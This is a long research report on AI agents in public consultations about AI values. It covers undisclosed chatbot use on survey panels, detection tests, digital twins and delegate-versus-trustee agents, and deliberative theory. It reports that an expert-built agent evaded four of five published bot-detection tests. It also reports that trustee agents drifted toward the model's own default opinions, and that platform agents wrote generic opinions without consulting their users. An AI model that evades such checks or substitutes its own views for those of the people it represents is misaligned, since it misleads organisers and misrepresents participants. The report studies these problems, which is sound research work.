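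Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026) report a similar figure for Prolific in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*. They compared the keystrokes of 928 participants with their submitted answers and concluded that about 9% had submitted text they had not typed themselves. In simulations, this much undetected outsourcing made measured experimental effects look about 10% smaller. Counting pasting alone would give a far higher figure. In a Prolific pilot described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026), 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question, but people do this for many reasons.

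The only direct observation comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They obtained the chat histories and completed-study records of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and matched the two by time. ChatGPT had contributed to an answer in 7,100 of 712,930 submissions, or 1.00%. Of these workers, 68.4% had used it in at least one submission, but 21 of them accounted for 64.1% of the assisted submissions. The researchers found no increase between December 2022 and February 2026.

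| | What the researchers counted | MTurk | Other panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon and colleagues | Surveys completed in an automated environment | 11–16% | 1% or less on each |
| Zhang and colleagues | Responses failing any of five tests | 41.0% | 6.0% (Prolific) to 19.6% (Qualtrics) |
| Xu and Malkin | Respondents with signs of AI-written text | Over 80% | Under 10% (Prolific) |
| Asher and colleagues | Participants whose text they had not typed | – | About 9% (Prolific) |
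| Sehgal and colleagues | Submissions to which ChatGPT contributed | – | 1.00% (Prolific) |

The figures for MTurk rise as the definition widens from software that completes the survey, to behaviour unlike that of a person tested in person, to any sign of an AI-written answer. Similarly, the figures for Prolific differ, at 9% of participants and 1% of submissions, because the 9% comes from three studies, while Sehgal and colleagues averaged over more than 127,000 studies of every kind. The 1% figure may be too low, because three-quarters of the workers regularly used other AI services whose records the researchers did not collect. Or it may be too high for Prolific as a whole, because the researchers selected regular users of ChatGPT.

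A consultation on AI values is probably at greater risk of undisclosed AI use than the average Prolific study. Sehgal and colleagues found that AI assistance was more likely in longer and better-paid studies, and a thoughtful consultation tends to be both. In 55.1% of the assisted submissions, ChatGPT supplied an attitude, preference or other personal response. Prolific's detector screens only open-ended questions, but about half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other fixed-format answers. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions for payment, including all 60 they had ruled on where the instructions clearly prohibited AI.

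Agents may not be the panels' main problem. Gordon and colleagues found that human answers differed in quality between types of panel, and that these differences had an effect several times larger than agents and AI assistance did. Litman, a researcher quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, found that respondents who looked like bots were often people abroad who spoke little English and took surveys for money. Some bought and sold MTurk identities on Facebook. In a consultation of US adults, such a respondent violates uniqueness just as an agent would.

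### Judging the answers themselves

Attention checks no longer offer much protection, even against small models that anyone can download. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) ran three such models through a test survey 600 times, and all three passed every attention check on its text and image pages. The alternatives are to record how respondents behave or to examine what they write.

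Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, compared these approaches. In January and February 2026, they had nine combinations of model and software complete a survey 40 times each, and compared the results with those of 3,242 people. Each combination failed at least one check, but no single check reliably caught them all. A check that caught one agent on every run often missed another entirely. Written answers separated agents from people much more clearly than timing or ratings did.

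That finding seems to conflict with *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, in which Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) tested existing detectors of AI text. They used AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI response a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The best detectors reached between 0.79 and 0.93 on answers that a model had written from the question alone. The best detector for each setting averaged only 0.61 against agents imitating a particular real respondent through a whole survey.

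The two results are compatible, because two groups can have clearly different averages while many of their members are hard to tell apart. Rilla and colleagues measured the distance between the average agent and the average person, whereas Wang and colleagues had to classify individual respondents. Wang's agents also worked from a detailed portrait of someone's writing style, while Rilla's had little more than an age and a gender to imitate.

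Wang and colleagues did better by looking for patterns across all of a respondent's answers, such as how much the answers vary in length. This raised the average AUROC to 0.75. With the threshold set so that it wrongly flagged 5% of humans, the method caught 27.7% of the agents, compared with 12.0% for the best existing detectors.

An organiser still could not use it to exclude people. If 37 of 1,000 respondents were agents, the share implied for Prolific, it would catch about 10 of them and wrongly flag about 48 people. More than four in five of those excluded would be genuine participants, who would lose their say in a public consultation. The five tests of Zhang and colleagues do much better, but at the same share of agents, around two in five flagged respondents would still be human. Rates like these are good enough for estimating how contaminated a sample is, but they don't justify discarding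 a particular person's answers without a further check.

### Why published tests lose force

Zhang and colleagues also asked an expert to build an agent, giving the expert full knowledge of their five tests and the chance to practise on the survey. The expert did not try to get past reCAPTCHA, but the other four tests never caught the finished agent. The six agents whose builders lacked this knowledge had been caught every time, which suggests that the tests work largely because the people running agents do not know what the tests are.

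The successful agent took an average of 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 per survey when the pay was $1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody could earn money this way. In a commentary on their work, *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) call this "not very reassuring" because the cost of agents has been falling quickly. It would have to fall by 84% to match the pay. Rilla and colleagues completed their survey with models running on their own computer, where the only running cost was electricity, but those agents were not built to defeat a known set of tests.

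Cost is also a weak barrier against anyone who wants to change the result and doesn't care about the fee. None of Westwood's seven polls would have required more than 52 fake responses, which would cost about $324 at $6.23 each. Obtaining 52 accounts that a panel accepts and selects would be harder. Zhang and colleagues believe that enrolment procedures on platforms such as Prolific make it difficult to launch many agents at once, so a panel's identity checks may protect a survey more than any question in it.

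Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to vary their tests and keep inventing new ones. Tchernichovski and Jacoby reply that this is hard to reconcile with science's reliance on shared, reproducible methods, because operators can learn from published tests which behaviour to suppress. Screening also removes only the agents that fail, so a falling failure rate on a well-known test could mean either that there are fewer agents or that the remaining ones are better at passing it.

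Secret tests avoid this problem, but outsiders can't check their results, which is the problem Westwood raised about Prolific's detector. An organiser could reduce both problems by writing new tests for each consultation, trying them on people in person, and publishing them with their error rates only after the consultation closes. Others could then check the estimate.

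## When an agent faithfully represents a person

An organiser who lets participants send declared agents has to find out whether each agent says what its person would have said. Detection tests can't establish this, because at best they show that software produced an answer, which the organiser already knows. The organiser can compare the agent's answers with the person's own, compare the collective result with the one the people would have reached themselves, or show the person what the agent said and ask whether they stand by it. An agent can do well by one of these standards and badly by another.

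### Answers, outcomes and endorsement

Comparing an agent's answers with the person's own is simple, but the person has to answer the questions the agent was supposed to answer for them, so the method is practical only for a sample of people or questions.

*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar et al., 2025) proposes judging agents by where the whole process ends up, and calls this *digital representation*. The paper argues that copying a person's answers is too strict a standard, because a perfect copy would also reproduce things that make no difference, such as turns of phrase. It also considers the standard too lax, since each contribution to a discussion affects what comes next and small errors can build up.

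Suppose that a group decides something through a mechanism τ, such as a voting rule or a mediator. Let π* be the way the real participants behave, and π̃ the way the group behaves once agents have replaced some or all of them. Either one leads to an outcome ω, and Q(ω) lists how good that outcome is for each participant. The definition is then:

Representativity(π*, π̃) = max over τ and Q of L( E[Q(ω) | π*, τ], E[Q(ω) | π̃, τ] )

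E is the average over the ways the process could go, and L measures the gap between the two lists. The maximum selects the mechanism and the way of valuing outcomes, among those under consideration, that give the largest gap. Despite the name, a lower number is better. Zero means that participants can expect equally good outcomes whether they take part themselves or their agents do.

Jarrett and colleagues tested this on records of British discussion groups with three to five members. The members had written opinions on a political question, an AI mediator had drafted a consensus statement, the members had criticised the draft, and the mediator had revised it. The researchers trained language models on the records of 1,828 participants and had them write the criticisms for 462 others. Participants valued the resulting statements about as much as those revised using their own criticisms, even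 when agents replaced the whole group. They valued statements revised using untrained models' criticisms significantly less. However, the people had still written their own opinions, and another model estimated how much they would value each statement. The researchers concede that fidelity is "most solidly grounded in human endorsement". They built the agents to simulate decisions and do not advocate using them in place of people who are accountable for a decision.

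An agent can pass this test simply because its input has little effect on the outcome. When Jarrett and colleagues replaced only one member's criticism, even their weakest model made little difference to the final statement, probably because the mediator tends to disregard outliers. In a vote among 10,000 people, almost any single agent would pass, since one vote rarely changes the result. Errors can also cancel out, as when one agent wrongly votes yes and another wrongly votes no, leaving the count correct but both people misrepresented. *Generative AI voting* (2024) simulated more than 50,000 voters in 363 real elections and found that AI choices differed from human ones, but that proportional counting rules could still produce fair results. Comparing outcomes is therefore a reasonable way to judge a large set of agents, but it cannot show whether any particular person was well represented.

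Asking people whether they endorse what their agent said addresses them as individuals, and it allows the agent to make their case better than they would have. But people may approve a fluent text that they would never have written, or reject an accurate one because they have since changed their minds. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, participants generally agreed that their agent had represented their opinions accurately and had said nothing they would not have said, although most were more satisfied when they took part themselves. This is evidence that they endorsed the agents' statements, but it does not show that they would have made the same ones.

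### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists have long disagreed about whether a representative should do what people want or what is best for them. A *delegate* carries out people's wishes, while a *trustee* uses their own judgement about people's interests. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative who sacrificed his judgement to their opinion would be betraying them. Hanna Pitkin, in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), concluded that neither role is sufficient alone. In her view, a representative must act in people's interest, but should not persistently go against their wishes without a good explanation.

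Comparing an agent's answers with the person's own assumes that the agent should be a delegate. A trustee will sometimes give a different answer on purpose, without knowing whether the person will endorse it later. Suppose a participant believes that a chatbot should answer every medical question. A delegate would vote for that rule, but a trustee might vote for an exception for questions about lethal doses because it judges that the participant would want one after thinking about it. The comparison would count the trustee's vote as wrong, but whether the trustee represented the participant well depends on what they say after reading its reasons.

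In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had language models act as both delegates and trustees. They invented 100 American voters and wrote a short biography of each. As a delegate, the model predicted how the voter would vote on a policy. As a trustee, it estimated how good a yes or a no would be for the voter in the short and long term, then voted for the option with the higher weighted total.

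On contested policies, the trustees' votes moved closer to the model's default (its vote with no voter in mind) as they gave more weight to the long term. GPT-4o's delegates agreed with its default 63% of the time, while its long-term trustees did so 83% of the time. For Claude Sonnet, the figures were 57% and 72%. Average support across models for increasing immigration rose from 59% to 92%.

On issues where experts largely agree, the trustees moved towards the experts' view. Support for restricting carbon emissions went from 75% to nearly 100%. But the models' defaults matched the expert view on every one of these issues, so the trustees may have been following their defaults again. Since the voters were invented, nobody could know whether they would have endorsed the result. The models are also old now, and newer ones may behave differently.

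The results on contested policies are the most relevant to a consultation on AI values, because experts have no settled view on how a chatbot should discuss politics or religion. If trustee agents replace their users' opinions with the model's default opinions, a developer who consults the public through them is partly consulting a language model, possibly its own. A delegate agent is safer, but it needs accurate information about what the person thinks.

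### Predicting one person's answers

An early test of this used data from Brazil's 2022 presidential campaign, when visitors to a website chose between pairs of policies from the two main candidates' programmes. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, used 8,719 of these choices, made by 267 people among 67 policies. They trained six language models on the choices of half the participants and had the models predict the other participants' choices from their political leaning, age, sex, education and location.

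The best model, LLaMA-2, was right 76.7% of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo 70.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models usually did better than a rule that assigned everyone the policies of their own side's candidate. All six were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and for people with a college education than for those without. Some models often changed their prediction when the researchers swapped the order of the two policies.

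These models are several generations old, but better models used the same way would still give two people with the same demographic details the same prediction. The model therefore represents a type of person rather than an individual. This can still be enough for a good collective result. Gudiño and colleagues measured how well a small sample reproduced the preferences of all 267 participants. A sample of 5% of the participants explained about 30% of the variation in the policies' popularity, and adding the models' predictions raised this to about 75%. Gudiño-Rosero's doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), which includes this study, still treats an accurate picture of the individual as a requirement for an agent to extend that person's participation.

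Newer digital twins use far more data about each person. Park and colleagues built agents for 1,052 people from long interviews. The accuracy of such agents is usually normalised, meaning it is divided by how accurately people reproduce their own answers when asked again. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), the interview agents scored 0.83 on a general social survey, compared with 0.74 for agents that had only demographic details. The public dataset Twin-2K-500 contains answers from 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions each, and twins made from it reached an accuracy of 0.72, or 0.88 normalised. These two figures imply that people matched their own earlier answers with an accuracy of only about 0.82, so even a perfect copy of someone would often disagree with the answers that person gives next time.

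*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested the twins on questions further from those used to build them. The researchers invited the people in Twin-2K-500 to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from privacy to hiring algorithms, and gave their twins the same questions. Accuracy here measures how close a twin's answer is to its person's, so a twin that answers 6 when its person answers 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.83. The researchers also measured correlation, which shows whether people who give higher answers than others have twins that do the same.

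| What the model had about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

A model given no information about the person came within two percentage points of the 75% accuracy, so most of that accuracy came from predicting what people in general tend to say. Correlation is more informative about fidelity, and it remained weak even though the 500 answers improved it. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports much the same for personality questionnaires, where models with low average error often gave answers close to what is typical of the population.

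Newer models have helped a little. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) had models predict how Democrats and Republicans see each other, where knowing someone's party should be useful. The average correlation was 0.22 for GPT-5.4 and 0.19 for the older GPT-4.1-mini. Choosing the right information may help too. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), a small model matched people's answers exactly 57.3% of the time when given their full survey record, and 62.3% when given a representation built from the relevant parts.

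An agent in a consultation could ask its person about the subject, which none of these twins could do, and asking might make more difference than having a longer record of the person.

### Habermolt

On Habermolt, the public platform that Low and colleagues run, an agent chats with its user and writes what it learns into a *memory*, a free-text document that it uses in every deliberation. It looks through the open deliberations on a schedule the user sets and joins those where it judges that it knows enough about the user's views. In each one, it writes an opinion of two to four sentences on the user's behalf. A user can also send the agent to a particular deliberation, and the agent then interviews them on that topic first. People who run their own agents elsewhere can connect them to the platform.

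Each deliberation is meant to produce a single statement that the group can agree on. Agents read one another's opinions, and any agent that thinks an important position is missing can propose a statement. Every agent then ranks the proposed statements, and the platform chooses a winner by the *Schulze method*, a voting rule that compares statements in pairs.

The Schulze method is useful when majorities form a cycle. Suppose nine agents prefer statement A to B by 6 to 3, B to C by 7 to 2, and C to A by 5 to 4, so every statement loses to another. The method counts indirect victories as well as direct ones, and an indirect victory is only as strong as the smallest majority in its chain. A beats B directly with a strength of 6, while B beats A only through C, with a strength of 5. A beats C through B with a strength of 6, while C beats A directly with a strength of 5. A wins because its victory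 is the stronger one in both comparisons.

A new statement can arrive after an agent has ranked the others. The platform then puts it in the middle of that agent's ranking until the agent next checks for new statements. Some of the rankings that determine a winner therefore include placements that neither the person nor the agent chose.

Low and colleagues used two language models as judges to compare the Schulze winners with statements from nine other methods. The Schulze winners fitted the participants' profiles and opinions best, but they were vague. On a five-point scale of how easily someone could act on them, they scored 2.2 from one judge and 1.5 from the other. The judges relied on the agents' records of what users think, so their ratings of fit are reliable only if those records are accurate.

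Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within a deliberation were to find out whether agents conveyed their users' own views. They used cosine similarity, which compares numerical representations of two texts and is close to 1 when the texts mean nearly the same thing.

| How the agent produced the opinion | Mean similarity | Number of opinions |
|---|---|---|
| From memory, without involving the user | 0.745 | 766 |
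| By an agent hosted elsewhere | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote from memory began with "Technical safety governance is". Low and colleagues suspect that the model's own tendencies were replacing what the agent knew about its user. The agents hosted elsewhere presumably ran on a wider range of models, yet their opinions were just as similar, so the cause is probably not a quirk of one model.

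The evidence is indirect, since similar opinions may be accurate if the users agree. The interview figure also comes from only 33 opinions, and users who complete an interview may have stronger views than others or choose more divisive topics. Still, the gap is consistent with agents falling back on generic positions when they have not asked users for their views.

Low and colleagues expected agents with more information to write more distinctive opinions, but agents with longer memories wrote opinions that were, if anything, slightly more like the others. The correlation between the length of a memory and an opinion's similarity to the others was +0.15.

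Interviews have their own weakness, because the agent's questions can sway the person's answers. *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* (Low and Duys, 2026), written by two of the platform's builders, gives the example of a ban on social media for children under 15. A parent who has just been asked about children's mental health online will lean towards a ban, but the same parent will lean against it if asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do. The agent could record either view faithfully.

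Users can correct anything the agent writes, and the platform then recalculates the result. Each week it also emails them one recent action that a language model has flagged as likely to misrepresent them. Only 8 of the 91 users for whom a platform agent had submitted an opinion had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been content or may never have looked, so an organiser cannot treat the lack of revisions as endorsement.

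The few detailed corrections show what agents got wrong. Low and colleagues examined 12 exchanges in which users complained about an opinion. Some users toned down claims that were too strong, changing AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. Others added a consideration the agent had left out, and one could not understand the text and wanted it simpler. The platform instructs agents to open with a clear claim, avoid words such as "however" and never present both sides, which may have caused some of these problems. Nine exchanges ended with a saved revision, and in the other three the user gave up.

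A correction usually updates the agent's memory, but it does not change what the agent has already said in similar deliberations, so the more active an agent has been, the more its user has to fix by hand. The platform also doesn't record whether the agent made a mistake or the user changed their mind. Low and Duys write that they designed revision as an afterthought and now consider it the most important part. In their experience, people don't check on an agent when nothing depends on the outcome. They might pay more attention if the consultation determined how a model behaves.

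### Correcting the total with a verified sample

An organiser who cannot rely on users to correct their agents can still correct the overall result by asking some of them directly. The method is *prediction-powered inference*. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, apply it to social surveys and point out that, for an average, it follows a classical technique from survey sampling. It takes the average of all the agents' answers and adds the average error found in a sample of people:

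estimate = mean of all agents' answers + mean of (person's answer − their agent's answer) in the sample

Suppose 10,000 agents vote on a proposed rule and 70% say yes. The organiser randomly chooses 500 people whose agents voted, verifies their identity and asks them the same question. Of these people, 62% say yes, compared with 70% of their agents. The agents are therefore 8 percentage points too favourable, and the corrected result is 70 − 8 = 62%.

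This is the same figure that the 500 people gave on their own, but the agents can make the estimate more precise. If the sample had happened to include too many supporters, 65% of the people and 73% of their agents might have said yes. The people's answers alone would then have given an estimate of 65%. With the agents, the correction would still be −8 points and the estimate would still be 62%, because the full set of agents shows that the sample leaned towards yes.

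How much precision the agents add depends on how often they disagree with their own people. For N agents and a sample of n people, the variance of the estimate is approximately:

variance = Var(agent's answer) / N + Var(person's answer − agent's answer) / n

If a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, one person's answer has a variance of 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.2356, so the average of 500 people's answers has a variance of 0.2356 / 500 = 0.000471. If agents answer differently from their person 20% of the time, and say yes 8 percentage points more often overall, then 14% of agents say yes where their person says no, and 6% do the reverse. The difference between person and agent then has a variance of 0.20 − 0.08² = 0.1936. The estimate that combines 10,000 agents with the 500 people has a variance of 0.21 / 10,000 + 0.1936 / 500 = 0.000408. A survey of about 577 people would be as precise, so the agents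 add the equivalent of about 77 people. If agents differ from their person only 10% of the time, the estimate is as precise as a survey of about 1,130 people.

In this example, if the agents' answers differ from those of the people they represent more than about 23% of the time, the corrected estimate is less precise than one based on the 500 people alone. The best model in the Brazilian study was wrong about that often. Giving the agents less weight fixes this. Their answers are multiplied by a number λ between 0 and 1 in both parts of the formula, where 0 ignores the agents and 1 counts them in full. The last column of the next table shows the results for this example with the λ that makes the estimate most precise.

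| Agents that mismatch their person | Worth of the result, full weight | Worth of the result, best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,130 people | 1,240 people |
| 20% | 577 people | 720 people |
| 30% | 387 people | 563 people |

The organiser has to estimate the best weight from the same 500 people, so the real gain would be somewhat smaller.

Gains in actual studies have been modest. With the best weight and a very large number of agents, agents can remove at most a share of the variance equal to the square of the correlation between their answers and people's. At the correlation of 0.20 that Peng and colleagues found, they would remove 4%, making 500 people about as informative as 520. Wei and Zhu predicted 83 outcomes in two American surveys from demographic data and gained the equivalent of 7–12% more respondents with conventional machine learning, and less with language models. Wang,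 Hunt and colleagues found that twins could not make up for a missing tenth of the participants in any of 12 behavioural experiments at their actual sizes. In one experiment, the twins' average effect was close to the human average, but their responses gave almost no information about which people responded more strongly.

An organiser could also use a language model to predict the overall result without any agents or participants. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that the best of 16 current models was as accurate as a random sample of 23 people on older surveys and 49 people on new polls. Personal agents that matched their users 80% of the time would be more accurate than that, so having one agent per person may be worthwhile if the agents represent their users accurately. Comparing two models' predictions can't replace asking people, because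 when the best model was off by more than five percentage points, the second-best was off in the same direction 93% of the time.

The correction requires the 500 people to be a random sample of those whose agents took part. If only enthusiasts reply, they may be the people who briefed their agents most carefully, and the correction will be too small. Using a correction from another group is also risky. Wang, Hunt and colleagues tried this with six models, using up to 500 human answers from a different sample. Five ended up within seven points of the human reference figure on average, but the sixth was still about 29 points away. Nobody had asked the second group of people the questions, so even the good results may not hold for them.

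The sampled people's agents must also work the same way as everyone else's. If the organiser interviews these people first and their agents learn from the interviews, those agents will make fewer mistakes than the rest. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) contains a related warning that using all the human answers to train a model leaves none for correcting it.

The people sampled must also answer for themselves. If all 500 asked a chatbot what to say and its answers matched their agents', the measured error would be zero and the wrong figure of 70% would go uncorrected.

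Even when all this holds, the method corrects an average, not the individual agents. Anthropic's 2023 experiment needed a separate rate of agreement for each opinion group, and the smaller group had about 35% of the members. A sample of 500 would include about 176 of them, giving a margin of error of roughly five points on a statement with 85% support, before any reduction from using the agents' answers. Differences of that size determined which statements became rules. The formula also works only on answers that can be subtracted, such as votes or ratings. It cannot correct an argument an agent made in a discussion or undo the argument's effect on the other participants.

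## Whether an agent can deliberate on a person's behalf

An agent that always said exactly what its person would have said might still be unable to take their place in a discussion. People hold discussions partly to find out whether they should change their minds, and a person who sends an agent misses that chance. The *argument from reflection* makes this an objection to delegated agents:

1. Public input has authority because it records people's considered judgement.
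2. A judgement becomes considered when the person meets other people's reasons.
3. A person whose agent attends a discussion does not meet those reasons.
4. So the result of a discussion between agents lacks that authority.

Authority here means that a developer has a reason to follow the result even where its own staff would have chosen differently.

Suppose a participant believes that a chatbot should refuse every question about suicide. In a discussion she meets a man who once talked to a chatbot at night because he could reach nobody else, and she concludes that a refusal can do harm. If her agent had gone instead, it could have kept to her original view, which she would have dropped had she been there. Or it could have predicted that he would persuade her, and changed her vote. She would have cast the same vote herself, but she still would not have considered the question, so a more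 accurate agent doesn't answer the objection.

The conclusion follows only if authority comes solely from considered judgement and people can reach that judgement only by engaging with other people's reasons. Both claims are disputable, as is the claim that an agent cannot bring those reasons back to the person it represents.

### Considered judgement as a source of authority

The first premise draws mainly on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. As Anthis and colleagues summarise him, he argued that deliberation lets the "unforced force of the better argument" prevail over coercion and bargaining power. Palomo Hernández stresses in *Towards Automating Deliberation* (2025) that Habermas required participants only to be open to agreement, without expecting them to reach it, and that any decision stays open to challenge.

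Palomo Hernández uses this standard to criticise the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator from Google DeepMind. Participants write their opinions and rank its draft statements in private, so they never defend a view to one another. He objects that the system takes people's preferences as given, when deliberation should also help them work out what to prefer. Delegating to an agent removes even more of the deliberation, because the person may read nothing, while users of the Habermas Machine at least read a statement based on other people's opinions.

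Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, apply this kind of criticism to agents directly. They judge uses of language models by six values that democratic institutions serve:

- *equality*: everyone has an equal right to contribute to decisions
- *authorisation*: people control and hold to account those who act for them
- *participation*: taking part in political life is good in itself
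- *conciliation*: people with competing interests find compromises, and the losers have a reason to accept the result
- *transformation*: people change their preferences by dealing with one another
- *collective intelligence*: decisions draw on what many people know.

Lazar and Manuali find that AI representatives do worst on participation and transformation, since people don't develop civic virtue by handing politics to an agent. The designs they reviewed also extrapolate from an initial survey and never let people update their positions. They think repeated exchanges between agent and person could fix this, but they see no such fix for the person's lack of engagement with people who disagree. They consider that engagement valuable in itself, beyond any improvement in the person's opinions. They also doubt that agents would be as diverse in their thinking as the people they represent.

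They concede that politicians often represent voters badly and that an agent could surely follow its person's preferences more closely, so they consider the experiment worth running. They also think that values such as equality and authorisation matter much more when a state uses its power than when people discuss how a chatbot should talk, and they see little harm in using language models to help the public design chatbots. Their case is therefore weaker against agents in a consultation on AI values than against agents in a legislature.

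Equality and authorisation do not depend on reflection. An election has authority even though many voters have thought little about their choice. Likewise, a developer could treat a count of faithful agents' votes as a record of what people want, but not as the public's considered judgement.

That claim would be untrue of many existing consultations too. Participants in Anthropic's 2023 experiment and OpenAI's 2025 study answered without any discussion. If the argument from reflection discredits agents, it also discredits much of what these consultations collected. An agent that interviewed its person for ten minutes might even prompt more thought than a screen of short statements. Critics should therefore hold agents and surveys to the same standard, but this does not show that agents meet it. In a survey, the person at least has to read each question and choose an answer.

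The reply also fails for consultations that do include discussion, including some about AI. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) describes a forum in November 2025 with a representative sample of 503 people in India and the United States. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* covers discussions held a month earlier, in which 202 people from across the United States and another 52 from Colorado considered proposals from Colorado's law on AI decision-making. Organisers pay for events like these so that people hear one another, and a participant who sends an agent defeats that purpose.

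### Whether people need to hear one another

The best-known evidence for the second premise comes from deliberative polls, which James Fishkin developed and now runs from the Stanford lab. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on *America in One Room*, which brought together more than 500 registered voters for a long weekend to discuss five major issues. Participants rated 49 policy proposals beforehand, and Democrats and Republicans were extremely far apart on 26. According to Stanford News (2021), the parties moved closer on 22 of the 26, and the shift was statistically significant on 19. A control group of 844 voters who stayed at home changed little.

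The comparison shows that the weekend changed people's opinions, but not which part of it did, because participants both received information and talked with each other. The change may not have lasted. PolicyEd (2022), an educational site, says that political attitudes moderated in the short run but people ultimately returned to their old views, although they were more likely to take part in civic life in the long run. The opinions an organiser records on the last day may therefore soon change.

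In *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, Westwood (2015) tried to isolate the effect of discussion. A decade before he built his survey-taking program, he analysed transcripts of a 2004 online deliberative poll in which 264 people in 15 groups discussed issues such as Iraq and free trade by voice. Coders recorded how well speakers justified each statement and whether they addressed it to a particular person. About 75% of the statements addressed to an individual had a solid justification, compared with 41% of those addressed to the whole group.

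On all four issues Westwood tested, each justified argument that people received from a more liberal participant was associated with a liberal shift of 0.21 to 0.34 points on a five-point scale. Arguments from more conservative participants were associated with smaller conservative shifts on three of the issues. Gains in knowledge did not predict opinion change. If Westwood is right that being addressed in person matters, a written summary of the discussion would be a poor substitute for attending it. However, the arguments were not randomly assigned, and speakers may have chosen to address people who already seemed open to persuasion.

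*Democratic Deliberation Within* (2000), by the political theorist Robert Goodin, offers the main alternative. Millions of people can't all talk to one another, so Goodin suggests that they imagine themselves in the place of others they have heard or read about and ask what those people would say about a proposal. On this account, conversation is useful because it starts a process of thought that can also start in other ways. Goodin and Niemeyer's *When Does Deliberation Begin* found some support for this in a citizens' jury on an Australian environmental issue. The jurors' attitudes changed more while they were taking in information than during the formal discussion. The study had no control group, though, and jurors may have thought harder about the information because they knew a discussion was coming.

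A randomised experiment tests the two accounts against each other. In *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation*, Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues (2023) recruited constituents of two US senators to consider immigration reform and analysed the responses of 402 of them. One group discussed the subject online in small moderated groups. A second worked through the same videos and trade-offs alone, on screens they could not skip quickly. The control group could see the same material but was free to ignore it. Everyone then answered 41 questions about the session, the issue and politics in general.

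| Effect compared with the control group, in percentage points | Discussion | Working alone |
|---|---|---|
| All 41 questions | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| Satisfaction with the session | 10 | 4 |
| Feeling that they had learned or changed their mind | 9 | 5 |
| Enthusiasm about the issue | 9 | 3 |
| Factual knowledge | 4 | 7 |

Working alone clearly had benefits, and the difference in knowledge was not statistically significant. Discussion had greater benefits overall, but mainly in how people felt about the experience. Some of that advantage may come from the extra time, since the discussions lasted 45 minutes to an hour and the other groups finished in 10 to 20 minutes. The experiment also doesn't show whose opinions were better reasoned.

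Discussion can also make judgement worse. *Deliberative Distortions* (2022) defines a person's *full-consideration* attitudes as those they would hold with unlimited information and reflection. Critics of deliberation claim that groups push people away from these attitudes by making them more alike, more extreme or more deferential to the socially advantaged. Anthis and colleagues suggest that agents could reduce the influence of status because they can write under aliases and take equal turns. However, Minozzi and colleagues found little evidence that race, gender, education or dislike of conflict reduced the benefits of their online discussions.

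Together, these studies support a weaker version of the second premise. Talking to others helps people reach a considered judgement, but people can also make some progress towards one alone if they do the thinking themselves.

### The comparison with elected representatives

Elected representatives routinely deliberate for other people, and few would say that a law lacks authority because most voters took no part in the debate. Low and colleagues present the agents on their Habermolt platform as a new form of representation, though they accept that representation creates a "legitimacy gap" because some people decide for others.

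The comparison with legislators is a weaker argument for letting agents deliberate on people's behalf than it seems. Legislators hear one another's reasons, may change their minds, openly use their own judgement and answer to voters for what they decide. If an agent changes its position during a discussion, the new judgement can't be that of the person it represents, who wasn't there, so it must come from a language model that nobody elected. The agent can avoid this by never changing its position, but then it only reports the person's existing views and doesn't deliberate.

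A person might still make the agent's judgement their own by deciding to trust it. The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to political shortcuts that demand "blind deference", which she defines as deference to people over whom citizens have no control. Goodin (2020), in *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference*, replies that deference is not blind when people have used their own critical judgement to decide whether those they defer to share their values and beliefs, even if they have no control over those people. Someone who follows a doctor's advice, for example, has judged that the doctor knows more than they do.

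Goodin's political example is the deliberative poll before Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic. Many participants at first opposed having two-thirds of Parliament choose the president, which they saw as a "politician's republic". They changed their minds when they realised that only political parties could run a nationwide campaign, so a direct election was more likely to produce a party politician. Goodin thinks people who learned of this result on television could reasonably have changed their minds too.

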